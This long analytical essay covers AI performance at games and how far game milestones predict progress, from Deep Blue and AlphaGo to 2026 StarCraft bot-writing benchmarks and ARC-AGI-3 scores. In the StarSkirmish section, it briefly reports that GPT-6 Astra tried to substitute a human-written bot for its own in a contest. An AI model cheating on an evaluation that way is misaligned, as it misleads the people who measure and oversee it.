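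The researchers first trained these connecting layers with questions such as which pieces stand on a certain file, which checks are possible, and where the pieces will be after a given series of moves. They then trained Queen on about 8,400 explanations written by GPT-5.6 Sol, after which its rating was 1782. In each of the seven rounds of practice that followed, Queen proposed three promising moves and analysed the position after each, and another language model merged the analyses into a single explanation. If Stockfish evaluated the new line of play as an improvement, the explanation became training material for the next round. By the end, Queen's rating was 2697, close to the median Lichess grandmaster's 2730.

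Queen's ability depends heavily on Leela. When the researchers replaced Leela's network with a written list of the pieces and their squares, which contains the same information about the board, Queen's rating fell from 1782 to 514. They made this comparison before the seven rounds of practice. Nobody put the version without Leela through those rounds, so it is unknown how much it would have improved. Novaknown's *Princeton's Grandmaster Chess 'Language Model' Rates 514 Elo* (2026) nevertheless subtracts 514 from the finished model's 2697 and concludes that removing the engine lowers Queen's rating by 2,183 points.

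The figure of 514 is also less exact than it looks, because the test assigns that rating to any model that loses all 32 games. The weakest opponent was rated 1978, so a complete beginner and a decent amateur could both lose every game. It is safer to say that the early model couldn't win or draw any games without Leela.

Leela's network was not enough by itself either. When the researchers kept it but skipped the training with questions about the board, the rating was again 514. Most of the chess knowledge was already in Leela, but the language model had to learn to read it. The 915 points that Queen gained afterwards came from reading it better, apparently with no change to Leela's network, though Stockfish helped by removing bad examples. Queen is still weaker than Leela's network by itself, which has a rating of 2987 when it chooses moves without any search. By the Elo formula, Queen would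 score about 16 percent against it.

Bhaskar and colleagues think Queen does more than copy Leela's moves. In 1,000 test positions with at least five moves of nearly equal value, Queen chose a different move from Leela's 538 times. But Queen could differ from Leela in these positions without playing much worse, so this doesn't show that it has chess judgement of its own. Its explanations are weaker than its moves. GPT-5.6 Sol, acting as judge, gave Queen 2.76 out of 5 for its use of chess concepts and gave itself 3.61. Sol was scoring its own work, which could have biased the result, but it also rated Gemini above Queen.

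The comparison between Queen and other language models is therefore lopsided. Queen leads Gemini 3.1 Pro by almost 500 points, but it contains a specialist network and Gemini does not. Even a small specialist can outperform much larger language models. Tang (2026), in *Generalization or Memorization?*, trained a model with 25 million parameters only on positions and their best moves, and it solved more puzzles than two chess-trained language models with 3 and 4 billion parameters. A language model's high chess score can thus come from training that has little to do with its general abilities.

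All these ratings are rough. A game with GPT-5.6 Sol often cost more than $15, so each model played only 32 games, and the paper gives no margins of error. Even against evenly matched opponents, 32 games leave a rating uncertain by 100 points or more in either direction. An error of that size could reverse the order of Gemini and Sol, but it is too small to close the gap between either of them and Leela.

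### Commanding an army in real time

Two tests of language models at *StarCraft: Brood War* appeared in the autumn of 2026, and they measure different abilities. In the first, Swerdlow's *Brood War Bench*, the models command the game while it is running. In September, 19 systems played one another once each, for a total of 171 games. Each system was a model with a particular setting for how long it should think, running inside its company's programming software, such as OpenAI's Codex or Anthropic's Claude Code.

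GPT-6 Astra at a very high thinking setting won all 18 of its games, and Claude Fable won 15. Swerdlow judged that no model got beyond beginner level. The models struggled to build mixed armies or stop simple attacks, and he thought a novice who tried an early rush with defensive towers would have beaten them all. AlphaStar had reached grandmaster level in *StarCraft II* seven years earlier.

The models lost many games because StarCraft keeps running while they think. At 24 frames a second, a model that thinks for 30 seconds misses 720 frames. Some models harassed the enemy base with a single worker, which worked remarkably well because the opponent would spend dozens of seconds thinking about the worker and do nothing else. In one game, Grok 4.6 issued only six batches of commands in 43 minutes and never produced a soldier. The undefeated version of Astra averaged 12.6 actions per minute,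 compared with MaNa's 390 against AlphaStar.

More thinking didn't consistently help or hurt. Astra did best at its highest listed setting, but GPT-5.6 Sol won 11 games at that setting and 13 at a medium one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. With one game against each opponent, only the large gaps in the table are good evidence of a difference in skill.

Poor coordination was another weakness. Codex often divided the work among several copies of the model, one for the economy, one for producing soldiers and one for leading them. The copies hardly communicated, so the one in charge of fighting sent each new soldier into battle alone while another was planning a large army. Codex coordinated its copies much better in games where Swerdlow gave it some direction. The results therefore depend on both the model and the software around it, and the test can't separate their effects.

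"Beginner level" is also Swerdlow's impression from watching, since the ranked games were all between models. Games against human beginners would help test that impression. Pausing the game while a model thinks would show whether the models plan poorly or carry out their plans too late.

### Writing a bot in an hour

The second test, StarSkirmish, removes the problem of speed by having a general-purpose language model write a specialist bot, which then plays without the model's help. McPheeters (2026) published the latest results in *StarSkirmish Bench v0.2* on 15 October.

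Each model has one hour to write a bot. It starts with a simple bot that can only gather minerals, the code of three demonstration bots, and ready-made tools for predicting battles and analysing maps. It can play practice games and read reports on them, but it cannot access the internet. Its entry is the code in the folder when the hour ends. Every model does this five times, and each of the five bots then plays 18 games against each of 13 opponents, ten of which are competitive bots written by people.

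GPT-6 Astra came first of nine models, followed by the cheaper GPT-6.1 Sol. Gemini 4 Argon, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 came next, practically tied, each winning 37 to 39 percent of its games. People still write much better bots. Against the three strongest of these, Stardust, PurpleWave and BananaBrain, Astra's entries won 7 percent of their games, or about 19 out of 270, which corresponds to a deficit of about 450 Elo points.

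The best predictor of a model's score was the number of practice games it played against the seven strongest bots during its hour. The leading models began playing these bots early, while they were still losing to them, and the weakest models rarely or never tried. This doesn't prove that hard practice caused the better results, since a model that programs quickly also has more time to practise. Claude Fable 5.1 did about as well as Opus 5.5 although it practised almost entirely against weaker bots. *An OpenAI model was caught trying to cheat at StarCraft* (Lane, 2026) reported in October that GPT-6 Astra had tried to substitute a human-written bot for its own in a StarCraft contest.

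The same model can produce bots of very different strength. Gemini 4 Argon's best and worst entries were 18 percentage points apart, compared with 9 for Astra, so five attempts are a small sample for ranking models that finish close together. The ranking also changed between versions of the test. In the first version, published on 26 September (McPheeters, 2026, *StarSkirmish Bench*), all the models worked in the same software, and Claude Opus 5.5 was level with Astra at the top. In the October version, each model used its own company's software and a higher thinking setting where one was available, and Opus 5.5 fell clearly behind. McPheeters also changed the opponents and the scoring, so the cause of the drop can't be identified.

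All the games are Protoss against Protoss on three two-player maps, so a bot can do well without knowing how to play as or against Terran or Zerg. McPheeters writes that real tournaments between bots are significantly harder. The one-hour limit puts the models at a disadvantage, because the programmers behind the human-written bots had no such deadline. McPheeters expects the best models to benefit significantly from more time and plans longer versions of the test. The October results don't include Gemini 4 Carbon or Claude Fable 5.2, which rank first and third in Game Arena's November table.

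## What game victories have predicted

People have tried to predict when machines would win at chess, Go and StarCraft, and have also used those wins to predict what machines would do next. Predicting a win accurately doesn't mean that the win is a good guide to later progress.

### Chess

In a 1957 speech written with Allen Newell, Herbert Simon predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. He expected computers to prove an important new theorem and write music that critics valued in the same period. He also thought that most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs. Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) quotes the speech.

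When the computer scientist William Rapaport asked Simon by email in 1998 for the source of the chess prediction, Simon replied that he regarded all four of his predictions as "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and would make them again (Rapaport and Simon, 1998, *citation needed for your prediction about chess*). He could fairly claim to have been right about the direction, but his forecast also included a date, which he missed by thirty years for chess.

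By 1990, forecasters could extrapolate from chess programs' ratings. *A Grandmaster Chess Machine* (Hsu, Anantharaman and colleagues, 1990) reports that the best program around 1966 played like an average tournament player, rated about 1500. Later programs passed 2000 in 1979 and 2200 in 1983, and Deep Thought was rated 2552 in the summer of 1990. The record had risen by about 50 points a year since 1979. Kasparov's highest rating was about 2900 on the team's scale, some 350 points above Deep Thought's. At 50 points a year, a machine would reach his rating in 1997.

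This calculation is easy in hindsight, though starting from 1966 gives nearly the same answer, 1998. David Levy, a former Scottish chess champion, says he got the date right beforehand. He had bet £500 in 1968 that no computer would beat him within ten years, and won. In HuffPost's *The Games Computers Play*, he recalls a later article in which he named 1997 as the first year a program would win a match against a reigning champion.

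Chess programs' ratings rose steadily because they depended on computer speed, which also rose steadily. According to Hsu and colleagues, looking one turn further ahead added about 200 points and multiplied the number of positions to examine by about six. A machine 1,000 times as fast could therefore look almost four turns further ahead and gain nearly 800 points. The team was planning such a machine, expected it to reach a rating of 3400, and thought it might beat Kasparov "perhaps as soon as 1992".

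Deep Blue arrived five years later than that and reached only a fifth of the planned speed. By the same rule, it should still have had a rating of about 3200, 300 above Kasparov's, and scored about 5 points out of 6, but it scored 3½. Six games are weak evidence, but the rule probably exaggerated the benefit of speed, since Carlini later measured diminishing returns on old hardware too.

Kasparov predicted the progress of computer chess less accurately than the engineers did. When a reporter asked him in January 1988 whether a computer would defeat a grandmaster before 2000, he answered, "No way". Deep Thought beat the grandmaster Bent Larsen ten months later.

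### Go

After Deep Blue's win, the astrophysicist Piet Hut said in The New York Times' *To Test a Powerful Computer, Play an Ancient Game* (1997), "It may be a hundred years before a computer beats humans at Go." The article added that a win at Go, which came 19 years later, would be a sign that artificial intelligence was truly becoming as good as the real thing.

Hut's pessimism was reasonable at the time. A Go player has about 200 possible moves at each turn, and the article calculated that a computer as fast as Deep Blue would need a year and a half per move to look 14 turns ahead, even after pruning. It would then struggle to score the resulting positions. Levy explains that strong Go players often prefer a position because the stones have "better shape", but cannot tell a programmer what that means. For these reasons, he expected a machine to reach world champion level around 2035.

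Both problems were obstacles to Deep Blue's method. In 2006, Plaat recounts, researchers introduced another method, Monte Carlo tree search, which samples possible continuations instead of trying every move. If a program samples ten continuations after each of two moves, and wins six after the first move and three after the second, it spends more of its next samples on the first move but still occasionally checks the second. The method greatly improved Go programs, but they then stayed at the level of strong amateurs for years.

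DeepMind's AlphaGo combined this kind of search with neural networks. It learned from positions in strong players' games and the moves those players chose, so nobody had to put "better shape" into words. AlphaGo beat the European champion, Fan Hui, 5–0 in late 2015 and Lee Sedol 4–1 in March 2016. In 2017 it beat Ke Jie, the world's top-ranked player.

Experts had expected a computer victory at Go to take at least another ten years, according to Google's *AlphaGo* (2016). Google had an interest in making its success look early, but Plaat, who worked on game-playing programs, remembers the same expectation. Scientific American's *How the Computer Beat the Go Master* contrasts AlphaGo's sudden rise with the ten years of work behind Deep Blue.

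The closest prediction came from Deep Blue's designer, Feng-hsiung Hsu, who wrote in *Cracking Go* (IEEE Spectrum, 2007) that a Go machine of world champion level was possible within ten years. He expected to build it by brute force, with hardware that examined 100 trillion positions a second. Go programs reached that level within the decade but by a different method, so he may have been lucky. Forecasters could extend a trend in chess, but they couldn't in Go, because programs had stopped improving and the method that eventually worked didn't exist yet.

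### StarCraft and the 2016 survey

A few weeks after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, 352 machine-learning researchers answered a survey about the future of AI. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports the results. The survey went to everyone who had published at two leading conferences in 2015, and 21 percent responded. For each of 32 milestones, at least 24 respondents estimated how many years it would take to become feasible, meaning that one of the best-funded laboratories could reach it within a year if it chose to.

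Levermore (2023) lists the median answers and judges which milestones AI had publicly reached by February 2023. The table gives five of the milestones that concern games or mathematics.

| Milestone | 10% chance | 50% chance | 90% chance | Reached by February 2023? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win the World Series of Poker | 1 year | 3 years | 5.5 years | Yes |
| Win at StarCraft | 2 | 5 | 10 | No |
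| Win at Go with less practice | 3.5 | 8.5 | 19.5 | No |
| Win at any random computer game | 5 | 10 | 15 | No |
| Prove and generate top theorems | 10 | 50 | 90 | No |

The StarCraft milestone was stricter than the table suggests. Korzekwa explains that it required a *StarCraft II* program that receives only a video of the screen and beats the best human players at least half the time. The median respondent gave this an even chance of happening by 2021. AlphaStar did not meet the condition, because it received data about units instead of a picture and never showed that it could beat the best players. Levermore first ruled that AI had reached the milestone but changed his mind within days, according to a note in Rethink Priorities' *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 "Expert Survey on Progress in AI"*.

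No program seems to have met the exact condition publicly since then either. Respondents gave a 90 percent chance within ten years, and that period ended in mid-2026. But they were estimating when such a program would be feasible, and a laboratory may have been able to build one but not wanted to. In 2019, people who knew more about machine learning than Korzekwa told him that playing from the screen was probably feasible. The forecast failed if one counts only public demonstrations, but nobody can say whether it failed as the survey worded it.

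A forecast with an easier condition for StarCraft looked more accurate. The AI policy researcher Miles Brundage gave a 50 percent chance that an AI system would beat a professional by the end of 2018, and AlphaStar beat the professional TLO on 12 December that year. But a single 50 percent forecast can't show much skill, because it would have been equally accurate if AlphaStar had lost.

Levermore scored the whole survey with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, where an event that happens counts as 1 and one that doesn't as 0. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always answers 50 percent scores 0.25. The researchers scored 0.21. Levermore considers this fairly good, partly because the score rose to 0.31 when he randomly swapped the forecasts among the milestones.

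That is a weak success, however. By Levermore's count, AI had reached 10 of the 32 milestones. Someone who gave every milestone a 31 percent chance would have scored 0.31 × 0.69, or about 0.21, without distinguishing StarCraft from theorems. But that person would have needed to know the total in advance, and Levermore's method of rounding probabilities down worsened the researchers' score. He also noticed that AI had progressed faster than the researchers expected at writing text and code, and more slowly at games and robotics.

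### How long machines took to catch up

AI Impacts has estimated how long machines took to go from beginner level to superhuman play at several games. *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft* (Korzekwa, 2020) gives about 21 years. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (AI Impacts, 2020) and *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) give longer estimates.

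| Game | Beginner level | Superhuman level | Years | Event that marks the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 1957 | 2006 | 49 | The program Rybka gets a higher rating than any human |
| Go | Before 1987 | 2017 | More than 30 | AlphaGo beats Ke Jie |
| StarCraft | 1998 | 2018 | About 21 | AlphaStar beats MaNa |

The end date for StarCraft is doubtful. Korzekwa describes AlphaStar's level in 2018 as "high professional" in his text and calls it superhuman only in his table. MaNa seems to have finished 13th on that year's professional circuit, and Korzekwa notes that AlphaStar compares less well with people if it can't give commands faster than they can. If "superhuman" means beating the best players at human speed, AlphaStar had not shown that it was superhuman by 2018, or on the ladder a year later. The start date is also doubtful, because it comes from private conversations with bot programmers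 about *Brood War*, whereas AlphaStar played *StarCraft II*.

The chess estimate uses a much stricter standard than the StarCraft one. It ends in 2006, when Rybka was rated 2902 and Kasparov, the highest-rated human at the time, was rated 2851. Deep Blue's win doesn't count because a machine can win one match without being the stronger player. If beating one strong professional were enough, as it was for StarCraft, the chess estimate would end with Larsen's defeat in 1988, after 31 years. That would shorten it by 18 years, nearly the length of the whole StarCraft estimate.

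Chess took longer than StarCraft by either standard, although StarCraft is by far the larger game. This doesn't mean StarCraft is easier, because its programmers started in 1998 with computers and methods that the chess programmers of 1957 didn't have for decades.

### What Deep Blue, AlphaGo and AlphaStar passed on

A win can help predict later progress if other systems use the same methods. In 1990 Deep Blue's builders, Hsu and colleagues, expected techniques related to theirs to advance network design, chemical modelling and even the analysis of language. In 2007 Hsu wrote that researchers were applying brute force to protein folding and scheduling. But he meant the general idea of searching through huge numbers of possibilities, and he named no system that had reused Deep Blue's programs or its chips, which could search only chess positions.

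Deep Blue's approach did not carry over to Go, the next milestone game, either. Plaat had learned to program games with minimax, as researchers had since the 1950s, and he describes their surprise when a search that deliberately skips moves worked much better in Go. So there is little documented support for Simon and Munakata's expectation that Deep Blue would lead to powerful applications, though chess programs still combine search with an evaluation function.

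AlphaGo led more clearly to later programs. In October 2017 DeepMind presented a version that had learned only by playing against itself, and it won 89 of 100 games against the version that had defeated Ke Jie. AlphaZero then applied the same approach to chess and shogi. *Hassabis on chess and AI* (Friedel, ChessBase, 2026) states that all modern chess programs are based on AlphaZero. This can't be literally true, because Stockfish already existed when AlphaZero beat it, but Stockfish now also uses a neural network to evaluate positions. People also learned from these programs. Magnus Carlsen, who holds the highest human chess rating on record, has called AlphaZero his hero.

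Theorem proving is an important case outside games. In 2024 DeepMind presented AlphaProof, a system for proving theorems that combined a language model with AlphaZero's method of learning. Aaronson's *Dispatches from the possibly last days of human relevance* reports that a later system, AlphaProof Nexus, settled nine of the mathematician Paul Erdős's open problems in May 2026. Nexus probably draws on AlphaZero to some extent, but the shared name doesn't prove how much.

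AlphaStar's legacy is harder to document. It learned first by imitating people and then through reinforcement learning, and AI companies now train language models in roughly the same order. But AlphaGo had also learned from human games before it played against itself, so the resemblance doesn't show that anyone took the idea from AlphaStar.

A famous win can also speed up later research by attracting money, so progress may follow even if nobody reuses the program's methods. Plaat writes that after AlphaGo's victories, people founded many start-ups and existing technology companies began looking into what AI could do for them.

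### October 2026

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released AI-written solutions or partial solutions to 372 open mathematical problems. They included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which the computer scientist Subhash Khot had proposed. Many optimisation problems are NP-hard to solve exactly, so programmers settle for solutions that are close to the best. The conjecture implies that, for a large group of these problems, it is also NP-hard to get even slightly closer to the best solution than a standard method does.

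Lean, a program that checks every step of a formal proof, has verified the proof. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) describes the reaction of his wife, Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had been working towards a proof for as long as he had known her. She complained that the paper was horribly written, and called its central construction "alien craziness", unlike the codes that specialists had been using. According to Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on 'Unique Games' Proof* (2026), three computer scientists rushed to publish a major result of their own when they heard rumours of an AI proof.

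Nine days after OpenAI's release, McPheeters published the StarSkirmish results. Even the best model's bots rarely beat the strongest bots written by people. Language models that played the game directly still played at a beginner's level in September. In November, Levent Alpöge used Anthropic's models to prove the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis, with 17.4 million lines of Lean code (Aaronson, 2026, *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*).

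These results are hard to reconcile with a single ladder of difficulty, on which a machine that can do a harder task can also do all the easier ones. Most people would consider proving a famous conjecture far harder than playing StarCraft, which a hobbyist's bot can do. The researchers in the 2016 survey ranked the two in the same order, giving top theorems a 10 percent chance within ten years and the StarCraft milestone a 90 percent chance. But AI began proving famous conjectures about ten years after the survey, while the StarCraft milestone apparently remained open, so the researchers had the order of the two abilities backwards. Their theorem forecast wasn't simply wrong, because that milestone also required a machine to generate its own theorems, and OpenAI's model worked on problems that people had chosen.

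A defender of game milestones can reply that the comparison is unfair. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 problems and that it produced results for only about 9 percent of them. The model also used an average of three hours of computing per result, whereas the StarSkirmish models had one hour to write a bot. A mathematician needs only one correct proof, however many attempts fail, but a bot has to beat its opponent repeatedly. It is also unclear whether the model that proved the conjecture was one of those McPheeters tested. With more time, or with training aimed at StarCraft, a general-purpose model might well write a bot that beats Stardust.

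All of this may be true, but accepting it means giving up the idea that tasks can be ranked on a single scale of difficulty. If the result depends on whether the machine can discard its failures, how much time it has and what it has trained for, then difficulty depends on the circumstances as well as the task.

The defender can also point out that AI as a whole progressed in the expected order. Machines beat the chess champion in 1997, the best Go players in 2016 and 2017, and professional StarCraft players in 2018, and they proved the Unique Games Conjecture in 2026. But these were different systems, and no one has shown that the proof needed the methods used for chess or StarCraft. The order also depends on when people chose to work on each problem and how much they spent.

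Game victories better support a narrower claim, that machines will eventually do well wherever a computer can check the result. AlphaZero learned from the results of its games, which a computer can determine without human help. Lean provides a similar signal in mathematics by accepting or rejecting proofs, so anyone who drew the narrower conclusion from AlphaZero would have been right to expect progress there. Aaronson makes a related point, writing that everyone who cared about "solving crisply-stated problems" is now in the same position as Moshkovitz.

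StarCraft fits this claim too, since the software determines who won and AlphaStar learned from the results. Weak play by models that may have trained very little on StarCraft doesn't refute it. However, the claim gives no dates, and it predicts little about work that a computer can't easily check, such as writing a good stage play.

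## How to choose a milestone game

The best choice of milestone game depends on whether people want to use it to inform the public about AI, to give researchers a problem worth working on, or to measure a machine's general ability.

Backgammon was useful for research but drew little public attention. In the early 1990s Gerald Tesauro of IBM built TD-Gammon, a program that learned backgammon by playing against itself. Canaan and colleagues report that it lost a 40-game series against Bill Robertie, a former world champion, by a single point, and that it changed how people play several opening rolls. They found little about it in the general press of the time. Deep Blue became famous five years later, but few other systems reused its methods. AlphaZero, however, trains a neural network through self-play, as TD-Gammon did.

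Neither game can measure general ability, because a program can be excellent at one game and useless at the next. Canaan and colleagues conclude that success in any single game cannot show human-level intelligence. Recent StarCraft results are consistent with this. McPheeters compared how well nine models wrote StarCraft bots with their places on a widely reported index of AI ability. The rank correlation was 0.26, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. GPT-6 Astra wrote the best bots but tied for fourth on the index. McPheeters suspects that companies tune their models for the best-known tests. If so, the index may be at fault, but nine models are too few to tell.

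### Criteria and objections

A game with many strong human players is a demanding test, because thousands of people have spent years finding good strategies and exploiting weak ones. But popular games produce books and recorded matches that a machine can imitate, as AlphaStar did. And once machines surpass the best humans, games against humans no longer measure further progress. Competition between machines, as in the Game Arena that Google opened in 2025, avoids this problem because the opponents keep improving.

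The public should also understand the result. Anyone can grasp that a machine beat the world champion, while a score of 7.8 percent on a set of puzzles needs explaining. But people read too much into the simple result. Canaan and colleagues cite the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who observed that people infer competence from performance. They expect the best Go player in the world to cope with a board of a different size and to be at least passable at chess. Those expectations hold for human players, but a program like AlphaGo needs further training even for variations of Go.

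Organisers should fix the rules of the contest in advance, including how the machine sees the game and how fast it may act, since people argued over both after AlphaStar's matches. Peter Stone and other researchers have drawn up such rules for a future football match between robots and people. The robots should not run much faster than a person, and they should communicate only through sounds that people can hear. If the robots then win, most spectators should agree that they won at football and not at a game that only looks like it. Still, nobody can foresee every advantage a machine might have, and a rule written too early may test the wrong thing.

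A good milestone game does not let a player win easily through one narrow skill, such as fast clicking in StarCraft. Designers can catch crude shortcuts by letting a program press buttons at random and seeing how often it wins. But chess programmers in the 1950s could not have learned from such a test that search could replace so much of a grandmaster's understanding. Critics can also abuse this criterion, since it is easy to call any method narrow after it has worked.

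Similarity to work outside games is a poor guide to which games will produce useful methods. Many people prefer games that make the same demands as that work, hoping the methods will carry over. Goodman and colleagues, in a study for the British Ministry of Defence, compared several games with military wargames on 14 features, such as hidden information and how rarely a player learns whether a plan is working. StarCraft and *Dota 2* were the most similar to wargames, and simulated robots, which have to learn to control their limbs, were the least. Yet OpenAI's *Dota 2* program learned with an algorithm that researchers had first used on those simulated robots.

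A graded score is usually more informative than a single dramatic win, which reveals little about how fast machines are improving. An Elo rating or a percentage lets people see progress years before a machine beats the champion, and it shows whether the champion lost narrowly. But a reliable score requires many games, and Kasparov could not have played Deep Blue 200 times. A score can also look more precise than it is, and few people will remember it.

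If a game is new to the machine, its makers cannot have supplied an opening book or trained it on a million matches. However, a new game has no experts, so the machine has to beat people who are also beginners. Once somebody publishes the game, it is no longer unfamiliar, and the organisers have to make another.

Limits on training data and computing power keep a contest from simply rewarding the richest entrant. Goodman and colleagues estimate that a single training run of AlphaZero cost more than $250,000, and that the *StarCraft II* results cost several million dollars, including the developers' pay. But an equal limit is hard to define. Canaan and colleagues consider comparing the energy used by the human and the machine, but point out that nobody knows how much of a human player's energy goes into the game rather than into staying alive. A buyer who wants a machine to do a job may also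 care little about how much training it took, as long as it is cheap to run.

### Measuring how efficiently a system learns

The AI researcher François Chollet argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that tests should measure how efficiently a system acquires new skills, not how skilled it is at one task. Suppose two programs reach a chess rating of 1600, one after a hundred games and the other after ten million. The first is more likely to learn an unfamiliar game. If a test measures only the rating, a developer can make up for a program's poor learning ability by giving it more practice.

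Comparing how people and AI programs learn a game is difficult because both start with some knowledge. A person who sees a coin, a spider and a fire in a video game guesses that they should collect the coin, attack the spider and avoid the fire. A fair comparison has to control for that knowledge on both sides.

Researchers had tested programs on unfamiliar games before. In general game playing competitions, which began in 2005, a program receives the formal rules of a game shortly before playing it. The General Video Game AI Competition uses arcade-style games that the programs have not seen. The Arcade Learning Environment, a collection of hundreds of old Atari games, is less strict, because developers know the games and can train their programs on them.

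Chollet's own test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), began with puzzles. Each shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns one grid into the other. The test stayed difficult for language models until 2024. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) argues that models then improved partly by training on huge numbers of similar puzzles. While solving one, Google's Gemini 3 referred to "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)". ARC uses those numbers for those colours, but nobody had told the model about this numbering or mentioned ARC.

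The third version, which the foundation released in March 2026, consists of small games without instructions. A player sees a grid of 64 × 64 cells in up to 16 colours and can press a few keys or click on a cell. The player has to find out what the actions do and what counts as winning. The games rely only on knowledge that nearly everyone has, such as that objects persist and things fall. They contain no letters, numbers or conventions such as green for "go". Nothing moves while the player thinks, so speed doesn't matter.

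There are 25 public games and 110 private ones. The private games are harder and deliberately different, so that practice on the public games helps less. Half of them are for testing the leading companies' models, and the other half are for a yearly competition.

The score for each level is (h/a)², where h is the number of actions a human needed and a is the number the machine needed. A machine that takes 20 actions where the human took 10 gets (10/20)² = 25 percent. The foundation stops a machine once it has used five times as many actions as the human, so the lowest score for a completed level is 4 percent. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the weights are 1/15, 2/15, 3/15, 4/15 and 5/15. If a machine matches the human on the first level, takes twice as many actions on the next two and then gets stuck, its score for the game is (1 × 1 + 2 × 0.25 + 3 × 0.25)/15, or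 15 percent.

Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept a game if at least two of them finished it. It then took h, the human figure in the formula, from roughly the middle of those who had completed the level. The foundation's statement that humans can solve all the games means that some people solved each one, though a typical tester may well have failed at many of them. A score of 100 percent means that the machine learned every game about as efficiently as a typical person who succeeded.

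### From under 1 percent to 100 percent

In March 2026 the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5 percent. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives 7.78 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol in July. The September figures come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, and the latest figures come from *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026).

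| Date | Model | Standard setup | Setup that preserves reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| December 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| December 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | |
| December 2026 | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

GPT-6.2 Astra was the first model to score 100 percent on ARC-AGI-3, as TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) also reports. Its predecessor had already used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96 percent of the levels.

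In the standard setup, the model can carry forward only the notes it writes. The other setup adds two settings, one that preserves the model's reasoning from move to move and one that condenses the record when it gets too long. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels of one public game with both settings on. Under the standard conditions, no leading model had got past the first level of that game.

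The higher scores are the better measure of whether these models can learn unfamiliar games, because people don't have to forget their reasoning after every move and the extra memory contains no advice about the games. The standard setup is still useful for comparing models from different companies under the same conditions.

High scores on the public games are weak evidence of learning when models use software with built-in strategies, because anyone can study those games in advance. Researchers at Duke University wrote such a program for a few of the public games. It raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 0 to 97.1 percent on a version of one game, but on another the model scored 0 with or without it. Zeng and colleagues report 99 percent on the public games with their own software, after rerunning the games that had gone badly. The foundation has released a program that scores 100 percent on the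 public games by replaying human moves.

It is less clear why the models did so badly at first. *DiG-bench* (2026) rewrote five public games as short strings of text, keeping their logic as close to the original as possible. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had scored 0.4 percent on the private games in March, completed every level of all five. Part of the original difficulty may therefore have been making sense of the grid. The foundation denies that perception was holding the models back, on the grounds that Opus solved a game from the same grids using the Duke software. But that software also let Opus analyse the grids with code, which may have done some of the interpretation for it. The *DiG-bench* result can't settle the question, because it covers only five public games and the text versions don't match the originals exactly.

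Outsiders also cannot check how much the companies trained their models on imitations of the games, as the foundation believes happened with the earlier puzzles. If the models had a lot of this training, their scores again measure practice. The foundation tries to exclude specially prepared systems from its official ranking, but to do so it relies on the companies' honesty.

The score also counts only actions. GPT-6 Astra used few enough to score 99.9 percent, but doing so cost almost $19,000 for 55 games, or about $340 per game. The foundation paid its human testers at most $140 for a session of some nine games, plus $5 for each game they solved, or about $20 per game.

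The yearly competition has stricter rules. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Competition* forbids internet access during the test and requires prizewinners to publish their code. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry that scored 75.56 percent on the public leaderboard with one graphics card and nine hours of computing. Tufa Labs eventually won with 72.56 percent, and nobody claimed the $700,000 grand prize.

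The foundation plans a fourth version for early 2027, which will test the ability to come up with new ideas. It has always said that its tests measure the remaining gap between people and machines and would have to change as the gap closed. The changes are fair because the foundation announced this policy beforehand, but the policy means that passing any one version can't show that machines have reached human-level intelligence.

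### One deep game or many small ones

Defenders of chess and Go can reply that many small games don't test what is most impressive about mastering a deep one. The ARC games have to be solvable in about 20 minutes, and successful testers took a median of 8.1 minutes, so nothing in these games can take years to understand. In chess, Plaat's rough guide puts a professional 1600 Elo points above a beginner. That is eight gaps of 200 points, and the better player would score about 76 percent across each gap. Someone who learns quickly may gain the first 400 points in a month but never get 800 points above a beginner.

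Deep games also leave room for a machine to surprise experts with discoveries, unlike a puzzle that an untrained person can solve in a few hours. TD-Gammon found better opening moves than people had found in decades of tournament play, and professionals study AlphaGo's games because it, too, found moves that improved on human play.

Results from autumn 2026 are good evidence that the two kinds of test measure different things. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9 percent on ARC-AGI-3 but played StarCraft like a beginner. This was partly because it was slow, which ARC-AGI-3 doesn't penalise. But the bots it wrote in an hour didn't have to wait for it to think, and they still rarely beat the best bots written by people. The ability to learn small games quickly evidently isn't enough to master a large one, at least not within an hour.

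The reply is weaker as a defence of the old milestones. AlphaZero passed every level of skill in chess but could not have reached even the first level in backgammon without new training. People had hoped that a game's depth would show more than how far a system can get at that one game.

Researchers may not have to choose between deep and shallow games. Plaat credits Go with two techniques that transformed how people program games, and AlphaGo needed both. Researchers introduced the first, Monte Carlo tree search, for Go itself. The second was deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network with many layers learns from the results of its own play. In 2013 researchers used it to train a program on simple Atari games, using only the picture on the screen.

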